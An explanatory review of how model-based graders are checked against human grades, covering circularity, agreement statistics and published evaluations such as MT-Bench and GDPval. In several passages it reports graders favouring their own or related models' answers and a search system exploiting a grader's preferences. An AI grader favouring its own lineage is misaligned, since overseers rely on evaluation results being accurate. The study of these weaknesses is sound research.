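# Validating a model-based grader against past human grades, and whether this escapes circularity

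## What a model-based grader is, and where circularity could enter

A model-based grader is a language model that assigns scores or pass/fail verdicts to another system's answers. Many papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. The evaluated system may be a chatbot, a search engine or an agent that works through a task with tools. Graders make mistakes, so evaluators usually justify their choice of grader by running it on answers that people have already graded and reporting how closely the two sets of grades match. These answers make up the validation set. If the match is good, the evaluator then uses the grader without human graders on new systems.

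Critics call this practice circular because, they argue, the evidence for the grader's reliability depends on the same judgement that is being tested. The objection is most pressing when the grader and the system it evaluates share a base model or a developer. The usual reply is that the evidence comes from outside the grader, because humans supplied the grades in the validation set. Whether this reply works depends on which problem the critic has in mind, since people use "circularity" to refer to at least three different problems.

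### Why open-ended answers need a grader

When a question has one right answer, a few lines of code can grade it by comparing strings. Anthropic's guide for developers calls this "by far the best grading method" for tasks that allow it. Many tasks don't, such as writing a travel blog post, where two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) judged it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade such questions. They also found that older automatic metrics, which measure an answer's similarity to a reference text, were ineffective. Agents are even harder to grade because they call tools and change files over many turns, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

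People can grade nearly all of this, but they are slow and expensive, and Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few that humans grade with care. A model-based grader is a compromise that can read free text more or less as a person does, at a cost closer to that of grading with code.

### What goes in and what comes out

In practice, a grader is a prompt plus a rule for reading the model's reply. The prompt contains the question, the evaluated system's answer, a rubric (instructions on what counts as good) and sometimes a reference answer. In Zheng and colleagues' prompt for single-answer grading, the rubric lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the grader must write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. In their prompt for pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers and chooses a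 winner or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison detects finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

Pass/fail grading is even simpler. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect. Its default instructions tell the grader to end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and a pattern-matching rule then extracts the letter. If the user names no grader, the model under evaluation grades its own answers by default. Users can turn on an error message to prevent this, but they have to know to do so.

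Whether a reference answer counts as outside evidence depends on who wrote it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as right. With the ordinary prompt, this happened in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately. With a reference answer in the prompt, the count fell to 3. But GPT-4 had written the reference answers in a separate step, so the improvement came from keeping the wrong answers out of view while it solved the problems, not from any human knowledge.

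### From essay marking to MT-Bench

Researchers have checked machine graders against human ones since the 1960s. In 1966 Ellis Page argued that computers could score school essays, and two years later he published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. Testing companies were using commercial successors by the late 1990s. Researchers considered such a program reliable if it agreed with a human rater about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. Critics objected that the programs scored surface features, and could point to gibberish essays that had received high marks. Zheng and colleagues applied the same standard to chatbots used as graders. They had six chatbots answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed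 with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also named self-enhancement bias, the possibility that a grader favours its own answers, but did not settle whether the graders they tested had it.

### Why evaluators reuse old human grades

Zheng and colleagues paid their voters only $1 a question, but human grading becomes expensive when it is repeated. A model-based grader's behaviour can shift whenever its provider updates the model, sometimes without notice, so *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls for continual re-validation. Collecting new human grades for every round would cost money and take weeks of recruiting and training. Past human grades, which people gave to earlier answers (usually from older systems), cost nothing to reuse.

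When two teams check their graders against the same past human grades, readers can also compare the results directly, whereas a new panel of people might be stricter or more lenient than the last. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues used this advantage in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), running 11 models on 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 human-graded items. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous chatbots, as the ground truth for its graders.

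Human grades given before the grader existed also have the advantage that its verdicts cannot have influenced them. Fresh human grades can lose that independence. When voters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning, and the voters were willing to switch in 34% of cases.

### Training lineage

A model's training lineage consists of its base model, its training data, the outputs of any teacher model, the reward signals used to train it, and its developer. A same-lineage grader shares a substantial part of this lineage with the evaluated system. "Substantial" has no sharp threshold, but the degrees of overlap are easy enough to tell apart, and the chatbots in the MT-Bench study illustrate most of them.

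- The same model: GPT-4 graded GPT-4's own answers.
- The same base model: Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B both started from LLaMA-13B, a model that Meta had released, and differ in the further training on top.
- Teacher and student: Vicuna learned from conversations that users had held with ChatGPT, so it is a student of OpenAI's models.
- The same developer: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI, and models in one family tend to share an architecture and much of their data.
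- Overlapping public data: two models from rival companies may still have read much of the same web.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use a shorter scale of three relationships between the grader and the model that wrote the evaluated system's training data: identity, inheritance (either model descends from the other by fine-tuning, or by training on its outputs) and membership of the same family. They also note that most developers do not disclose training data, so an evaluator often cannot establish the lineage of either model. Dietz and colleagues consider reserving one model family for grading, but concede that overlapping training data may defeat even this.

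The teacher-and-student case is easy to overlook, and its effect is hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna-7B on only 3,000 conversations, chosen to include at least three turns by GPT-4. GPT-4 then gave this model an average of 5.95 out of 10, against 2.74 for the LLaMA-7B it started from. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little data can quickly teach "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". It is unclear whether the parenthesis is right. People may have liked the new style just as much, in which case GPT-4 graded well, or GPT-4 may have been partly rewarding its own style. We can't tell which from the GPT-4 and MMLU scores.

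### Three problems under one name

The simplest case of circularity is *self-certification*, in which a model's verdicts are the only evidence for the quality of its own work. Inspect does this by default when the user doesn't name a grader. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that all grading of models by models is circular, because grading and answering are the same kind of judgement and so one cannot justify the other. It argues that using a better model or a calibrated grader would not change this.

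One example comes from search research, where a toolkit called UMBRELA prompts a language model to grade how relevant a text passage is to a query. Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best systems from a 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of public tests for search technology, and compared UMBRELA's ranking of them with the ranking from human grades. The two rankings differed on about 8% of pairs. When they re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's own grades and ranked the systems again, the difference rose to 18%. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades, where 1 is a perfect ordering, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 on human grades. The re-sorting did improve the results by human judgement, so a developer could sensibly do it, but it made UMBRELA useless for measuring those results. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*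 (2024) describes a team that had already exploited this in the real competition with an entry that used model-generated judgements as its last sorting step.

*Shared error* is a different complaint, that the grader and the evaluated system tend to make the same mistakes even though they are separate models. The grader may then mark the system's characteristic errors as correct, even if people have checked the grader thoroughly. This is correlation rather than circular reasoning, but the literature often files it under circularity. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) does so when it warns that shared training data or architecture leads graders to reward text that merely sounds like a language model's. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) observes that a common underlying model or a similar prompt is enough to cause the problem unintentionally, and uses models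 from two different families to guard against it. It is uncertain how much changing families helps, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable.

*Leakage* occurs when a grader is tested on human grades that were already used to develop it. High agreement may then reflect memorization. This can happen by accident because public datasets can end up in training data, and *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) acknowledges this possibility for the TREC grades on which it tested its grader. A milder form involves no training. An evaluator who rewrites the rubric until agreement rises has fitted the rubric to those grades. A simple precaution is to keep separate grades for testing. When Zheng and colleagues turned Vicuna into a grader, they used 20,000 human votes for training and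 2,000 for choosing the training settings, then tested it on the 3,000 votes from their main study.

Human grades are the natural remedy for self-certification because no model produced them. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* implies that they are not enough. Checking against them can reveal shared errors only if the validation set contains those errors and the human graders caught them. Bavaresco and colleagues raise the possibility that people and model graders sometimes agree because similar biases affect both. Avoiding leakage requires human grades that played no part in building the grader. This is easy to arrange with new grades, but close to impossible to prove for old grades that have been public for years.

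### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 answers from older systems, 70% of which humans passed, and runs a grader over them. The grader passes 95% of the answers that humans passed (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of the answers that humans failed (its specificity).

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans passed | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Humans failed | 60 | 240 | 300 |
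| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

The grader is somewhat lenient. It passes 72.5% of the answers, compared with 70% for humans, and most of its mistakes are bad answers that it passed.

The evaluator now wants to compare two new systems, one from the same model family as the grader and one unrelated to it. Neither produced any of the 1,000 old answers. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both systems as on the old answers, a system with a true pass rate of *p* would on average receive a reported rate of 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.75*p*. The reported gap between the systems would be a quarter smaller than the true gap, but with enough answers the better system would still score higher.

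That result depends on the error rates being equal for the two systems, and the table cannot show that they are. Suppose the grader passes a larger share of its relative's bad answers than of the rival's. The relative then gets passes that humans would have refused, and if the difference is large enough, it wins a comparison it should have lost. An error that is larger for one evaluated system than for another is called a differential bias.

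## How agreement with human grades is measured

Comparing a grader's pass/fail grades with human ones produces four counts, like those in the running example's table. Most published checks condense them into one statistic. The choice of statistic can make the same grader look excellent or mediocre, and so can several decisions the evaluator makes before the grader runs.

### Collecting the human grades

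The evaluator first samples answers, preferably at random from the kind the grader will later handle, and has people grade them. The human graders should work independently of each other and of the machine. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the study's author graded 50 answers from identical packets, with the models' names and all machine verdicts hidden. The stricter clinician judged 52% of the answers appropriate. Four model-based graders each accepted more, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The evidence of leniency was weaker when the study used the more lenient clinician as the standard, so a team with only one human grader could have reached a different conclusion depending on whom it hired.

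Human graders disagree about some answers, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with those. In *POET* (2026), two clinicians used a 0–3 scale to rate machine-written eligibility criteria for clinical trials. The team kept only the 145 ratings out of 200 on which the clinicians agreed, and the grader matched 112 of these, or 77%. Leaving out the other 55 very probably raised the figure, because the grader could have matched at most one of the two clinicians on each. When the team merged 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, agreement rose to 88%.

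*PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses an even looser definition, counting any score within one level of the clinician's as agreement. It reports 79% to 93% agreement across six criteria. On a five-point scale, a grader that always answered 3 would meet this definition unless the human had given a 1 or a 5. Readers can't compare these percentages with one another, although all of them are called agreement.

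### Tuning on one part, testing on the other

The evaluator then splits the graded answers into two parts. The evaluator uses one part to adjust the grader by rewording the rubric, adding graded examples to the prompt, and choosing the score above which an answer passes, and holds out the other for the test.

*LEGAL-UQA* (2024) illustrates how much tuning can raise agreement. It tested a grader on 1,116 answers to legal questions and found 89.2% agreement with the human grades. Trying different cutoffs on the same answers raised this to 96.2%. The study acknowledges that it did not test the new cutoff on held-out answers, so nobody knows how much of the gain would hold on new ones. The answers also came in nine sets that covered the same 124 questions. In such a case, all answers to a question should go into either the tuning set or the test set, because otherwise the evaluator tunes the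 grader on one answer to a question and tests it on another.

Some teams tune model-based graders without human grades by clarifying the rubric until several graders give the same scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five graders on three datasets. Clearer rubrics increased the graders' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people.

### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

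After tuning, the evaluator scores the held-out answers and compares the results with the human grades. The simplest statistic is exact match, the share of answers where the grader's grade is the same as the human's. In the running example it is (665 + 240) / 1,000 = 0.905.

Part of that would have happened by luck. Humans passed 70% of the answers and the grader passed 72.5%. Had the grader handed out its passes at random, both would have passed 0.70 × 0.725 = 0.5075 of the answers and both would have failed 0.30 × 0.275 = 0.0825, which makes 0.59 in total. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

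κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. For the running example, κ = (0.905 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.77.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers are good. Suppose humans passed 950 of 1,000 answers, and a useless grader passes all 1,000 without reading them. It agrees with the humans 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0.

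| Grader and validation set | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, humans pass 70% | 0.905 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Same grader, humans pass 95% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Grader that passes everything, humans pass 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By exact match, the useless grader scores higher than the one from the running example. The same problem occurs in real data. Humans gave full credit to 1,067 of the 1,116 answers in *LEGAL-UQA*, so a grader that always gave full credit would have agreed with them on 95.6%, compared with 89.2% for the real grader. The real grader passed 958 of the 1,067 good answers (a sensitivity of 89.8%) and failed 37 of the 49 bad ones (a specificity of 75.5%). Its κ was only 0.336.

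The middle row of the table shows a weakness of κ. The grader makes errors at the same rates as before, but κ drops from 0.77 to 0.55 because the answers are different. In extreme cases κ becomes almost meaningless. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a κ of −0.11 for one criterion, even though the grader and the humans gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When almost every grade falls into one category, chance agreement is so close to observed agreement that a few answers determine κ.

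One remedy is a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses in a study of legal simulations. It fixes chance agreement at 1/k for k categories, regardless of the grades people gave. For pass/fail grades it reduces to 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. This removes the paradox but no longer penalizes the grader that passes everything, which now scores 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. Sensitivity and specificity avoid both problems, though they require reporting two numbers instead of one. An evaluator can also use them later to correct a reported pass rate.

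### Twenty-one graders, corrected for chance

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, made the largest comparison of exact match with κ so far. They ran 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. The newest graders dated from March 2026. The team suppressed the models' built-in reasoning to keep conditions alike, so the models might do better with reasoning switched on.

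On MT-Bench, exact match ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and κ from 0.38 to 0.51. Exact match exceeded κ by at least 33.8 percentage points for every grader. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, and about 10 on RewardBench, where the grader picks the better of two answers.

Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance. They argue that with three possible verdicts (A wins, B wins, tie) in balanced proportions, chance agreement is about one third, so an exact match of 0.85 corresponds to a κ near 0.48. But the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), which is about 0.78. A more likely reason for the gap is that exact match leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, whereas κ apparently includes them. A κ of 0.48 implies that grader and human agreed on roughly 65% of all pairs. This fits a separate measurement in *The Alternative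 Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), where OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority of the human graders on 68% of three-way MT-Bench verdicts. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from how the graders handle ties, which is still a good reason to distrust the 85%.

A grader's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another, partly because the MT-Bench scores were so close that tiny differences changed the order. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

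Consistency also did not guarantee quality. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, almost always repeated its verdict when asked again (a test-retest reliability of 0.992). But it also had the strongest bias of the 21 models toward answers in a particular position in the prompt, and its κ on JudgeBench was 0.29. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report κ alongside exact match, swap the order of the answers, repeat each run at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds.

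RewardBench also shows how κ can fail. Its standard loading script always puts the better answer first, so the correct verdict is always "A". Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the grader's share of "A" verdicts, and every grader gets a κ of 0, however good it is. The team had to shuffle the answer positions to make κ informative.

### Scales, ranks and JUDGE-BENCH

For scores from 1 to 10, exact match is usually too strict, so evaluators use correlation instead. Spearman's correlation compares how the grader and the humans rank the answers. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a grader that took two points off every answer would have a perfect Spearman correlation but fail many students who should pass.

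*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics for this reason. Correlations show whether the grader orders the answers correctly, the mean absolute error shows how far its scores are from the human ones, and Cohen's κ at the pass mark measures agreement on whether a student passes, which is the decision that matters most to the student.

Bavaresco and colleagues used both κ and Spearman's correlation in JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets. The results varied so much by task that the averages are not very informative. GPT-4o's mean κ over the categorical tasks was 0.28, but its κ was 0.84 when it judged how well answers followed ordinary instructions and −0.24 on one set of safety ratings. On graded scales, its mean Spearman correlation was 0.50, and individual correlations ranged from 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations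 to 0.82 for reasoning on school maths problems.

The safety figures need some care because the team substituted a random grade whenever a model refused to grade or gave an unusable reply. This pulls κ towards zero but doesn't explain the values below zero. The human safety grades weren't a firm standard either, since individual raters reached a κ of only 0.27 with their own group's verdict.

On graded scales, all the models' scores were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. All the models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about model-written text, which is a weakness in a method meant for grading models. The two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer graders may well agree with people more, but the results of Norman and colleagues suggest that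 agreement still varies between tasks.

### Comparing with people and setting a pass mark

Whether a κ of 0.5 is good depends on how well people agree with each other. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, had at least two clinicians score each answer. It measured how closely its panel of graders matched the clinicians' average, then compared this with the agreement between pairs of clinicians. The comparison slightly favors the panel, because an average of several people's scores is steadier than one person's and so is easier to agree with. *MATRI* (2026), which evaluated a maternal health assistant, reduces this advantage by comparing each expert with the average of the other experts.

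Evaluators mostly set the pass mark by custom. *Replacing Judges with Juries* cites the usual bands, in which a κ above 0.8 is strong and one above 0.6 is moderate, and notes that opinions differ. *Reading Between The Lines* accepts a prevalence-adjusted κ of 0.70 or higher as strong evidence, requires a second statistic to support values from 0.60 to 0.69, and does not base its main claims on anything lower. The grader in the running example has an ordinary κ of 0.77 and a prevalence-adjusted κ of 0.81, so it is moderate by the first standard and strong by the second. The grader that passes everything has a prevalence-adjusted κ of 0.90, so it would also count as strong by the second standard. These fixed thresholds are not based on how the evaluator will use the grades.

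### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues proposed asking instead whether the model grader represents a group of human graders better than one of the group's own members does. If it does, an evaluator has some justification for using the model instead of hiring another person. Their test requires at least three people who have graded the same answers, and 50 to 100 answers are usually enough.

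1. Leave out one person. For every answer, measure how well the grader's grade matches the grades of the remaining people, and how well the left-out person's grade matches them.
2. Count the share of answers on which the grader did at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the grader is. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
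4. Repeat this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests at once.
5. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The outcome depends heavily on the allowance, ε, so an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can determine whether the grader passes. Suppose that on 100 answers the grader matches the others better than Anna does on 15, Anna matches them better on 20, and they tie on the other 65. The grader's share is 0.80 and Anna's is 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the grader wins (t = −2.5), although it did slightly worse than she did. With ε = 0.1, it doesn't win (t = −0.8). Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. With ε above 0.3, nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset, and with ε below 0.05, nearly every one failed.

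At the recommended values, none of the six models passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, while most passed on several simpler tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Adding four human-graded examples to the prompt often helped. Asking the model to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the humans' collective view approximates the truth. They prove that the best possible grader under the test returns the majority vote, or the mean score on a numerical scale. A grader that was right where the majority was wrong would therefore lose points. Weak human graders also make the test easier to pass, so the researchers ask evaluators to report how well the humans agreed with each other.

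Lopsided grades can distort the test too. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, humans gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave the top score almost everywhere, so it passed on consistency even though its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the human scores over the whole dataset.

The requirement that the same people grade every answer is often hard to meet with past human grades. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human grades per answer, replaces one with the model's grade, and checks whether agreement within the mixed group is no worse than within the all-human group. About 100 answers are often enough. The model-based graders passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

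### Agreement by criterion

Average agreement across a rubric's criteria can be fairly high even when agreement varies widely from one criterion to another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers conversations with users who show signs of psychosis. Its panel of three graders reached a κ of 0.74 with the human consensus, but κ for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

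In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-health questions, the grader agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more closely than a junior doctor did on accuracy (a κ of 0.79 against 0.66) but less closely on completeness (0.44 against 0.57). Averaging the two criteria would have hidden that the grader was a poor substitute for a doctor on completeness.

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and five model-based graders scored about 3,000 responses to questions from Rwandan community health workers, from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The best grader, Claude-4.1-Opus, matched the clinicians on four criteria. GPT-5 matched them on two and was too harsh on eight, and Gemini-2.5-Pro matched them on one and was too lenient on eight.

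"Matched" here means that a grader's estimated average score on a criterion was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average, which the team called equivalent. A grader can meet this standard and still disagree with the clinicians about most individual responses, and to a large extent the graders did. The mean κ was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians. It was 0.53 between two models, but this higher agreement is not evidence that the models were right.

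Nearly all the graders gave nearly every response a perfect score on demographic bias, but the clinicians did not. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) found a similar failure despite much higher overall agreement. A panel of three graders reached a κ of about 0.95 with two physicians on whether a model had given in to a simulated patient. But the panel never used the category "avoidance", which the physicians assigned to 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations.

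Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI's HealthBench, which reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 of its criteria. HealthBench graders check whether a response meets specific conditions written for that case, such as naming a drug and its dose. Graders in the Rwandan study rated their general impressions on a five-point scale, so the difference in results may come more from the rubrics than from the graders.

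Agreement can also depend on whether a criterion concerns substance or style. Length is the easiest feature of style to measure. In the Rwandan study, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.2 for the clinicians, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. All the graders except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content. A preference for length does not seem to appear in every set-up, however. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict when graders chose between two answers on MT-Bench.

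Legal writing is hard to grade because a text can have the form of a good judgment and still get the law wrong. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the exam that qualifies lawyers for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but the official committee passed none of them on the written judgment. A model-based grader also assessed the judgments, and its assessments often diverged from the committee's. Karp and colleagues describe invented facts, wrong citations of provisions and weak reasoning, all of which can occur in fluent legal prose. Three models and one exam are too few to establish how often a grader would miss such faults, or whether style caused this one to diverge from the committee. The results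 do show that a good score on questions with fixed answers doesn't guarantee good written work.

### Single answers and rankings of systems

All the statistics so far concern single answers. Many evaluators mainly want to know which system is better, and a grader can be wrong about many answers and still be useful for this. Suppose humans grade 500 answers from system X and 500 from system Y, and pass 70% of X's and 66% of Y's. Grader A misgrades a fifth of the good answers and a fifth of the bad ones from each system. Grader B makes only 50 mistakes in total, but in all of them it passes a bad answer from Y.

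| | X's pass rate | Y's pass rate | Agreement on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70% | 66% | |
| Grader A | 62% | 59.6% | 80% |
| Grader B | 70% | 76% | 95% |

Grader A ranks the systems in the right order and grader B does not, so an evaluator who chose grader B for its higher agreement would have the wrong grader for ranking the systems.

To check a grader's rankings of systems directly, the evaluator needs human grades for answers from many systems. The usual statistic is Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that the grader orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. In the comparison of 60 search systems by Dietz and colleagues, the two rankings ordered 8% of pairs differently, which gives a τ of about 0.84. Five systems form only ten pairs, so one wrong pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.8. If only a handful of systems wrote the answers, a validation set of 1,000 may therefore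 be very small for measuring agreement on systems, even if it is large for measuring agreement on answers.

Even a high τ can come from easy pairs, since most graders will rank a strong system above a weak one. Evaluators tend to need help comparing systems of similar quality. The *MATRI* team used the grader cautiously, mainly to compare versions of their assistant during development, and relied on clinicians for the final safety assessment.

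### What 50 answers can show

Small validation sets are common because expert time is expensive. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had only 50 graded answers, 35 good and 15 bad, and the grader passed 33 of the good ones and failed 12 of the bad ones. The grader then agrees with the human grades on 45 of the 50 answers, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's formula for proportions, runs from 79% to 96%. With the full 1,000 answers, the interval runs from 89% to 92%.

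The other statistics are even less certain. κ is 0.76, with an approximate interval from 0.55 to 0.96, so the true value could be below the customary "moderate" band or well inside the "strong" one. Specificity, which is calculated from only the 15 bad answers, is 80%, with an interval from 55% to 93%. If humans had passed 95% of the answers, a set of 50 would contain two or three bad ones, and the evaluator would learn very little about how the grader treats them.

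The effective sample size can be smaller than the number of grades, because grades for answers to the same question may not be independent. The 1,116 grades in *LEGAL-UQA* cover only 124 questions, and a grader that misunderstands a question may misgrade all nine answers to it. *Agreement Without Alignment* accounts for this kind of dependence by resampling related items together when it computes its confidence intervals.

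An evaluator who can collect only a few human grades can deliberately include more bad answers. This changes exact match and κ, since both depend on the proportion of bad answers, but sensitivity and specificity stay interpretable as long as the evaluator picks the extra bad answers without regard to how the grader scored them. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers for a different purpose. Their test checks whether a grader is worse than one person by more than a generous margin, which takes far fewer answers than estimating how often the grader is wrong.

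## What published AI evaluations have done to check their graders

Most recent evaluations that use a model-based grader compare its judgments with people's on at least a sample of answers. The samples range from a few dozen answers to several thousand comparisons, and the definitions of agreement range from strict to very loose. In three of the evaluations below, the grader was one of the evaluated systems or a descendant of one.

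### Graders measured against professionals

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. Many of the tasks call for a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Professionals from each occupation compared unlabeled work by models and by a human professional, and said which was better or called it a tie. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average, so OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, to make the same comparisons.

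The grader's agreement with an expert averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. Each verdict counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Opposite verdicts therefore give an agreement of 0, and a tie against a win gives 0.5.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. A tie is never more than half a point from any verdict. Above that floor, the grader has 15.7 points and the experts have 20.8, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of what a second expert would. *GDPval* sets aside Cohen's kappa and similar statistics as less applicable to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores like these and would have corrected for chance.

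The evaluated systems included GPT-5 itself, three other OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. OpenAI found that the grader agreed less with experts when grading capable OpenAI models, and linked this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

Part of the drop may have occurred because strong models' work is harder to judge. Weak models' work usually loses to a professional's, so graders agree about it easily, and even a grader that always preferred the professional would do well. But the experts also had to judge the strong models' work, and the grader came closest to their level of agreement on models from other developers, which suggests a problem specific to OpenAI's models. The agreement figures can't establish that the grader favoured those models, because they don't show the direction of an error. A grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would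 lose as much agreement as one that was too lenient.

The experts may not have been fully blind either, because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

OpenAI calls the grader experimental, does not consider it a full substitute for human experts, and still recommends comparison by them. It excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from the agreement figures because the grader often could not grade them or was likely to grade them unreliably. Some of these tasks needed internet access, and others needed programming languages that the grader could not run.

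*MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, applied the same formula to pass/fail verdicts on single rubric items. Its grader agreed with a person on 96.2% of verdicts, and two people agreed with each other on 99.8%. The weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.91. Its rubrics explain much of the difference from OpenAI's results. They cover details that a person can look up or calculate, such as a figure within a stated tolerance or a required field, whereas OpenAI's experts had to choose the better of two reports. HealthBench's rubrics are specific in the same way.

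*MKA* reports that its grader reached 96.4% of the human ceiling, and the same calculation gives 93% for OpenAI's grader. The two seem about equally close to the human standard by this measure, but comparing their disagreements gives a very different result.

| | Grader and human disagree | Two humans disagree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 34.3% | 29.2% | 1.2 |
| *MKA* | 3.8% | 0.2% | 19 |

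The grader in *MKA* is far more accurate than OpenAI's, but replacing it with a person would remove nearly all of the disagreement, while replacing OpenAI's grader with another expert would remove only about a seventh. The ratio of 19 is imprecise because the human disagreement is so close to zero, but it is clearly the larger of the two ratios.

### Accepting a grade and giving the same one

Human graders can also judge whether the model's grade is acceptable. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used questions based on business cases. Software generated a rubric for each question, and a model-based grader scored the answers against it. Human experts first wrote their own rubrics and gave their own scores, then reviewed the automatic ones.

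The experts' scores were within ten percentage points of the grader's in only 40% of cases, and two experts' scores were that close to each other in 46.7%. The Spearman correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' was 0.54. Yet the experts called the automatic grading acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of cases, and the automatic rubrics in every case.

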